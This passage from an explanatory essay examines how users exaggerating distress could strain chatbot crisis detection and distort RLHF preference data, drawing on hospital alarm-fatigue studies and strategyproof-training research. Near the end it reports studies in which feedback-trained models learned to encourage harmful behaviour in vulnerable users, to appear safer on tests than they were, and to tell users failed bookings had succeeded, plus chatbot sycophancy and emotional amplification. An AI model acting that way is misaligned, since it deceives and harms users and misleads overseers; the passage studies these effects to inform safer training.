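| People with explicit signs missed | 150 | 150 | 450 |

Only about one more user in a hundred would have to write something that sets off the flag to double the false positives. But if the system looks mainly for talk of suicide, as Anthropic's classifier seems to, exaggerating an ordinary bad week wouldn't set it off. The doubling is therefore better read as a test of how fragile the system is than as a forecast.

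Overstatement could do harm even if the threshold did not change. Suppose the reviewers behaved like most of Bliss's students and opened a random share of the flags equal to the share that were real. At first they would open 12% of the flags and find about 161 of the 1,350 real cases. After the false positives doubled, they would open 6% and find about 85. Actual reviewers should do much better, because they can read the conversation, and doing so is their main job rather than an interruption to another task.

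### How the threshold could keep rising

The last column of the table could be one round of a repeating cycle. Inflated messages make flags less reliable, so the developer raises the threshold to protect its reviewers' time. The higher threshold misses 300 more people, probably those who described their intentions most mildly. Some of them try again in stronger terms, and so do users who are in no danger but had become used to a certain response. This makes flags less reliable again, which gives the developer the same reason to raise the threshold further.

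Several things could stop this escalation. When people in real danger use stronger language, the system can detect them again, so some of the 300 return. Users also run out of stronger things to say, as they did in the ten-user model. Others may give up and leave, which stops it but helps nobody. The developer could also hire more reviewers instead of raising the threshold.

No developer appears to have reported raising a threshold because users exaggerated. OpenAI has said it is willing to accept false positives, which suggests the opposite priority. The hospital studies support the idea that people respond less when alarms are unreliable, but the rest of the spiral is conjecture.

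This spiral is also limited to crisis detection. A developer has little need to ration ordinary kindness, so someone who writes "I've been a bit low" could still get a good answer however high the threshold for human review became.

### Where the comparison with monitors fails

Making alarms less sensitive can work in a hospital because a heart monitor's alarm doesn't get louder when a nurse is late. Chatbot users, however, may react to any change in what the chatbot responds to, so making it less sensitive to distress could lead them to overstate their distress more.

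Unlike a nurse, a model doesn't tire, and it would treat the ten-thousandth "I can't cope" like the first unless something else in the conversation had changed. But if its developer retrained it to discount the phrase, the model could start discounting it for every user at once. Nurses lose trust in alarms individually, and they can regain it. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that a nurse who had just had to rescue a patient would respond faster to that patient's later alarms, but such rescues were too rare for them to test this.

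A chatbot with memory could judge distress more like a nurse who knows the patient. It might learn that one user says "I can't cope" every Monday and is fine by Tuesday. Discounting the phrase for that user alone would reduce false alarms and still let the chatbot take others seriously when they say it, but would be dangerous in any week when the user meant it.

### What happened when hospitals cut their alarms

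Boston Medical Center cut the alarms on its cardiac unit from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*, nobody attributed any adverse events to the change. Staff widened the default limits for heart rate, adjusted the settings for individual patients, and upgraded heart rate alarms from "warning" to "crisis". In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's head of clinical engineering recalls that staff responded more once the remaining alarms were all actionable, and were "keenly listening" for them. That's what you'd expect if staff had been discounting the frequent alarms, though fewer alarms would also have reduced any overload.

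Smaller changes can help too. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a US study in which staff adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43%, and the researchers found no loss of safety.

Such results are weak evidence about rare disasters. In the San Francisco study, the 12 long episodes of ventricular tachycardia came from only six of 461 patients in a month. A single unit could make its alarms less sensitive and miss no emergencies for months only because none occurred.

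A randomised trial offers better evidence, though about a different kind of alarm. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* tested alarms that alert staff when a patient starts to get up. On wards that used them heavily, reducing their use was "non-inferior" to usual care, meaning that any increase in falls was unlikely to exceed a limit the researchers had set. The researchers couldn't tell whether removing the alarms completely was equally safe.

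Staff don't always regain their trust in alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit that changed its default settings and trained its nurses, but this wasn't enough to reduce alarm fatigue. Only 24 nurses completed the surveys both before and after the change. Nearly all of them agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced trust.

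Hospitals can also delay an alarm briefly to see whether the problem passes. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but it would also have slowed help for babies who needed it. Joshi and colleagues note that low oxygen for more than a minute is linked to death and disability in very premature babies.

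Drew and colleagues recommend basing alarms on more evidence. The machines in their study recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity, but the bedside screen showed only two. In some false alarms, movement had distorted every view except one, and that one showed a normal heartbeat. A monitor that used all seven could reject such alarms without becoming less sensitive to real ones.

A chatbot could do the equivalent by considering the whole conversation and, as in triage, asking questions before alerting anyone. Unlike a silenced monitor, it can respond kindly while it finds out more, as long as it doesn't keep someone in immediate danger waiting for help.

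## How overstatement could distort preference data and RLHF

Overstated messages could also change the chatbot. If a user rewrites "I've been a bit low" as "I honestly can't cope any more", the new message could enter training in three ways. A developer could use it as a prompt and ask raters which of two answers is better. The user could rate the reply, or choose between two replies, and exaggerate that preference too. Or software could treat the rewrite as implicit feedback that the first reply had failed.

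### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices into scores. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that someone chooses A is

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the odds) then equal r(A) − r(B), which is A's reward advantage. An even split means an advantage of 0, and an advantage of 1 means about 73% of choices go to A.

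Suppose two equally large groups of users compare a warmer answer with a plainer one. The first group chooses the warmer answer 60% of the time and the second group 30%, so the pooled rate is 45% and the plainer answer wins. If the first group exaggerates and chooses the warmer answer 90% of the time, the pooled rate is 60% and the warmer answer wins.

| First group chooses warmer | Second group chooses warmer | Pooled rate | Reward advantage of warmer answer |
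|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 30% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

Whether anyone gains by exaggerating depends on what the 60% means. If six in ten members always want the warmer answer and the rest never do, the group can reach 90% only if some members pick the answer they don't want. But if every member slightly prefers the warmer answer and picks it six times in ten, each can gain by picking it every time. The second group can respond by never picking it, which produces the tie in the last row. The data then show which answer each person prefers, but no longer how strongly.

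Exaggeration also distorts the data more than carelessness does. The first group's move from 60% to 90% changes 15% of all choices. If 15% had flipped at random instead, the pooled rate would have risen only from 45% to 46.5%, and most choices would still have favored the plainer answer.

### Strong words with milder meanings

An overstated prompt can distort training even if everyone who judges the answers is honest. The effect depends on who the judges are.

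Paid raters see only the text. If users come to say "I can't cope" about an ordinary bad week, raters may still prefer answers suited to someone in serious trouble. A model trained on those preferences would keep responding strongly to strong words. Users would still have a reason to exaggerate, but people who meant the words literally would get a suitable reply.

Users who rate the replies they receive know how they feel, but their ratings create a different problem. Suppose that, among users who say they can't cope, 70% of those who mean it prefer a reply that asks about their safety, compared with 30% of those who are exaggerating. If one in ten is exaggerating, 66% of the whole group prefer that reply. If six in ten are, only 46% prefer it, and the model learns to leave the question out. Someone in real trouble then gets a less careful reply because other people used the same words to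 exaggerate. This resembles the way people discount unreliable alarms, except that here nobody has to decide to do it.

More context would help in both cases, because a reward model can't tell the two kinds of sender apart when given only a single sentence, but may be able to when it is also given the earlier conversation.

### Why exaggerating a preference can pay

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that some existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof.

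In one of their examples, one labeller cares about warmth and the other about practical advice. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of warmth and no advice. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. But the labeller who wants warmth can pretend to dislike advice as much as the other labeller likes it. The two views on advice then cancel out, and B wins on warmth alone. The dishonest labeller gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the honest one gets nothing.

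A lonely user who wants more sympathy could do something similar by marking down every reply that contains practical tips, even if they don't mind tips. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a single labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a quality that nobody really cares about.

They prove that with k labellers, any method that completely prevents this (a "strategyproof" method) can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

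Using the median instead of the average would partly protect against overstatement. Suppose five people want a chatbot's warmth set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. The average is 5, but the person who wants 6 can raise it to 5.8 by asking for 10. The median is also 5, and asking for 10 doesn't change it. That person could move the median only by asking for less than 5, which would take it further from what they want. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about Francis Galton's contest to guess an animal's weight, in which nobody could have pulled the median towards their own view by lying.

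Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea. It estimates separately how much each labeller values each quality of an answer, with a margin of error. It then takes the median value for each quality, and chooses the model that does best if the true medians are as unfavourable as the margins allow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most a labeller can gain by misreporting is

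κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of qualities, n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

The trained model can still fall short of the best one, by an amount that depends on √(d/k) + k√(d/n). Adding labellers (k) reduces the first term but increases the second. If k doubles, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons (n) to keep the second term the same. A developer could ask this of paid staff, but hardly of users who rate a response once a month. The method also requires knowing who made each choice, and it assumes that a developer can adjust every quality independently, for example by making a chatbot warmer without making it less brief.

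### When only the direction of a choice counts

A different result suggests that ordinary RLHF may already resist exaggeration under some conditions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider labellers who always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. If everyone's choices go into one anonymous pool, the trained model behaves as if it picked a labeller at random for each question and copied their choice. Someone who already chooses the warmer answer every time can't choose it any more often, so pretending to care more doesn't change the model's behaviour.

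This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples come from methods that estimate how strongly each person feels and use those estimates to choose a policy. But the protection is only approximate when people choose inconsistently, as the first group did at 60%. The protection also requires the training questions to match the ones people later ask, and each person's benefit to be a weighted sum of a fixed set of qualities.

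Ignoring intensity harms people who care a lot. Suppose nine users slightly prefer the plainer answer, which is worth 1 to each of them, and one user in crisis badly needs the warmer answer, which is worth 20 to that user. The warmer answer would do more good overall, but a model that copies a random labeller gives it only one time in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss has no upper limit. In four sets of real choices, including those of 2,387 people who compared AI responses, the loss was limited because the preferences were less lopsided. None of these sets was specifically about distress, where it seems much more likely that a few people have urgent needs and many have mild ones.

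They also describe a way to guarantee that nobody's benefit falls below a chosen floor. This could protect the user in crisis, but it still adds up people's reported preferences, so it probably brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

### Paying for accuracy with influence

Both of those theories assume that training happens once. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), labellers give feedback in every round, perhaps weekly, and each tries to keep as much influence as possible. They report the probability that one answer is better than the other, rather than choosing between them. After each round, the system finds out which answer customers actually preferred and reduces each labeller's weight according to the squared error of their report.

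Under this rule, labellers who exaggerate lose influence. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the warmer answer. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Hao and Duan prove that with this rule, honest reporting is a labeller's best strategy, and the average gap between the system's performance and the best labeller's shrinks towards zero. That gap persists if the system just averages the reports.

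They also find that using the median doesn't ensure truthful reports in their setting. People in Galton's contest are assumed to want a result close to their own estimate, but these labellers want the system to use their own report. They therefore have a reason to report values near the median they expect.

Hao and Duan tested their method only in simulations with randomly generated preferences. The method would be difficult to use for emotional support because it needs a trustworthy result to check the labellers against. If the customers who supply that result exaggerate too, the method will reward labellers for predicting the exaggeration.

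### Whether real people misreport

These theorems show what a labeller could gain by misreporting strategically, but not how many labellers do so. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested how people behave in a non-AI experiment where a group's decision was the average of its members' votes. Participants don't seem to have misreported strongly, and the result fell between what honest and fully strategic voting would have produced.

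Chatbot users have even less reason to try to influence training through their ratings, because one rating among millions hardly changes the next model. They would have more reason if a rating also changed the replies they later received, through memory or personalisation.

People change their behaviour when they know an AI is learning from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants accepted or refused a proposed split of money. Those who thought their decisions would train an AI refused unfair splits more often, even if they would never face that AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the stakes were between $1 and $6, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

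The participants acted as if they cared more about fairness than they otherwise would have, which is an unselfish kind of overstatement. They continued in a later session, after learning that they were no longer training anything. That makes it a little more plausible that people could keep exaggerating after they no longer have a reason to.

The behavior may not have been a calculated strategy. In a follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants could earn more, both now and later, by accepting unfair offers. They tended to reject those offers, which suggests they were acting on intuition.

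Labellers can also shift their answers because of what they believe about the AI. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared the same pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more often, though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. Similarly, a rater who has heard that chatbots are cold might reward warmth more than they want it, to correct the model rather than to deceive anyone.

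Some labellers may not have a firm preference that they could misreport. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

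Wu also flipped known proportions of the choices used to train two reward models. Flipping 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, and flipping 33% halved the larger model's gap. But flipping 10% lowered the models' accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the problem.

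The errors did the most damage when the two answers had similar scores. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores left Wu with almost no useful signal, but flipping the 30% with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact. A warm reply and a plain one to a mildly unhappy message would probably score similarly, so even modest exaggeration could matter there.

### Feedback in the chat log

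Users who never rate a chatbot's replies still react to them in conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied these reactions in two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They count rephrasing a request as negative feedback, along with pointing out errors and asking for missing details. If a user rephrased "I've been a bit low" in stronger terms, this scheme would count the new message as negative feedback on the first reply.

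If a developer trained the model to avoid replies that led to such complaints, the model would learn to answer mild messages better, and users would have less reason to strengthen them. But if the developer trained it only on replies that seemed to satisfy people, the model would learn from the warm reply to the stronger message and might never correct its thin reply to the mild one.

A reward model may also underrate the better answer. Liu and colleagues had a strong model write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, working either from the request alone or from the request and the complaint. When a reward model was given the complaint, the two kinds of answer did about equally well. When it was given only the request, the answers that addressed the complaint won just 19% of the time. A reward model given only the words "a bit low" could likewise rate a reply that addresses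 the user's underlying trouble as excessive.

It is also hard to tell what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of users' messages later in a conversation. *WildReward* (2026), which used 10,000 samples from WildChat, classed about 82% of follow-up messages as neutral and 17% as negative, so hardly any were positive. The two teams used different definitions and samples, but a developer would also have to choose a definition. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the cases people had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

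Even real feedback can favor the wrong response. *WildReward* describes users who complained after the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found users who praised a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. An angry reply to a crisis referral is also ambiguous, since users may be annoyed by a referral even if they needed it.

Liu and colleagues found that using the content of users' complaints in training improved a model's answers to short benchmark questions, but not to longer and more complex ones. They also found that simply promoting answers users had liked and suppressing those they had disliked could make a model worse.

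### What happens when a model learns to please

Thumbs-up ratings are easier to interpret than chat logs, but training on them can also make a model behave harmfully. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Although the model had already been through safety training, within a few rounds it learned to encourage them.

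The model learned the same thing when only 2% of the simulated users gave this kind of feedback. It identified those users from clues about their character and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else sensible advice.

This shows that an honest majority may not outvote a small group that overstates its distress. The Bradley–Terry example combined both groups' choices into one score for each answer. A real model can adapt its answer to the message, so the people who write a certain kind of message have the most influence over how it responds to that kind. If people who write in desperate terms reward replies that treat every setback as a catastrophe, the model could learn to give such replies to desperate-sounding messages, including messages from people whom those replies would harm.

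Williams and colleagues didn't test users who exaggerate. They used a language model to simulate all their vulnerable users, who were gullible or dependent. They argue that the result matters if even a small fraction of real people would give similar feedback, which seems likely.

The obvious fixes only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set. It improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In a travel-booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from telling users that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

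### What raters overlook in a supportive reply

The way a chatbot sympathises may also intensify a user's distress. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected GPT-5.6 replies to 2,991 Reddit posts from venting and advice communities. The model answered each post three times, with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two other models then checked the replies for nine behaviours.

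Emotional amplification, or raising the emotional intensity of the exchange, appeared in 18.6% of the replies. If someone writes that a colleague was rude and the chatbot calls it a devastating betrayal, they may use stronger words next time because they now see it that way. Their feelings would have changed, so the stronger words wouldn't be an overstatement. Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and didn't measure the effect on users, so this remains a possibility.

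Amplification didn't differ reliably between the three versions, but the friend was more likely than the therapist to agree with the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame. The researchers count amplification and both kinds of agreement as "endorsement".

Venting posts received more endorsement and soothing from the model than requests for advice did. They contained more negative and all-or-nothing language, but they also differed in what people were asking for. The strength of the emotion probably explains little of the difference in endorsement, which shrank only from 0.31 to 0.23 standard deviations after Chi and colleagues adjusted for negative emotion, topic, length and conflict with other people.

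In their third study, with 94 US adults, most of the ordinary raters noticed a form of endorsement in only 60% of the cases where two clinically trained raters agreed it was present. The ordinary raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn little preference for either style, so it wouldn't correct a model that had drifted towards endorsement for some other reason.

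Expert ratings aren't a perfect standard either. The two trained raters agreed well about soothing (kappa 0.80) but much less about endorsement (0.40), and the comparison covers only 30 instances. Endorsement can also be the right response, such as when someone really has been treated unfairly.

### When only the most upset people respond

Feedback can look inflated even if nobody exaggerates, because some people are more likely to give it. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are very upset. Of these, 80% prefer a warmer answer, compared with 40% of the other 900. Across all users, 44% prefer the warmer answer, so it loses. But if half of the very upset users give feedback and only 5% of the others do, the developer hears from 50 very upset users and 45 others. Of these 95 users, 61% prefer the warmer answer, so it wins.

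The very low share of positive feedback in *WildReward* would fit this pattern, since dissatisfied users may be more likely than satisfied ones to say how they feel. It could also mean satisfied users just move on to their next request.

Weighting can correct unequal participation. If each very upset respondent counts as two people and each of the others counts as 20, the total returns to 44%. The method requires the developer to know how often each group responds, and it assumes that respondents have the same preferences as nonrespondents in their group. Asking a random sample of users for ratings, and following up with those who ignore the request, would need fewer assumptions.

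Weighting doesn't correct for exaggeration, because it counts exaggerated answers the same way as honest ones. It could make the problem worse if the developer grouped users by how upset they seemed in their messages, since those who overstated their distress would be put in the wrong group. Medians and other strategyproof methods can stop people from gaining by answering falsely but, unlike weighting, can't make up for missing answers from people who stayed silent.

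### Pairing mild and intense versions

The most direct remedy for prompts that overstate distress is to train on pairs of messages that state the same facts in mild and intense language. Raters would compare the same two answers to each message, but different raters would see the mild and intense versions so that nobody noticed the pairing.

The developer can't simply require an answer to get the same reward after both messages. Under Bradley–Terry, only the difference between two answers to the same message affects the choice, so the raw rewards for different messages aren't comparable. The developer should compare the advantages instead. If D(mild) and D(intense) are the warmer answer's reward advantages after each version, training could add the penalty

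λ × [D(mild) − D(intense)]²,

where a larger λ pushes the two advantages closer together. If raters chose the warmer answer 45% of the time after the mild message and 60% after the intense one, the advantages would be −0.20 and 0.41. The penalty would then be about 0.37λ, and it would disappear if wording made no difference.

A very large λ would be a mistake, because strong wording carries some information, as the Copenhagen callers' worry ratings did. The training set should also include pairs in which severity changes but the tone stays calm, so that the model still learns to respond to severity.

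A model could also make the two advantages equal, and so avoid the penalty, by brushing off both messages. The developer would therefore still need good answers to mild messages, perhaps written by clinicians. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of training on messages about distress. It is promising mainly because it would act on the first link in the chain.

Pairing wouldn't correct exaggerated ratings or misread follow-ups. To address these problems, a developer could show raters a representative sample of the model's current behaviour before they start, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend, so that they don't overcorrect for faults the model no longer has. Chi and colleagues suggest combining users' ratings with separate checks for behaviours such as endorsement, which language models could carry out at scale. Their two judge models agreed fairly well with the trained raters, but such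 judges may share blind spots with the model they are checking.

Developers would also need a better way to detect distorted data. Wu found that statistical tests could detect when as few as 10% of choices had been flipped, but only by training several reward models or comparing them with one known to be clean. A developer could build a clean reference model using ratings from people who judge answers to imaginary messages and have nothing to gain from the result. But if that model were several years old and the meaning of "I can't cope" had changed since then, the developer couldn't tell from the test whether the new ratings were distorted or the old ones were out of date.
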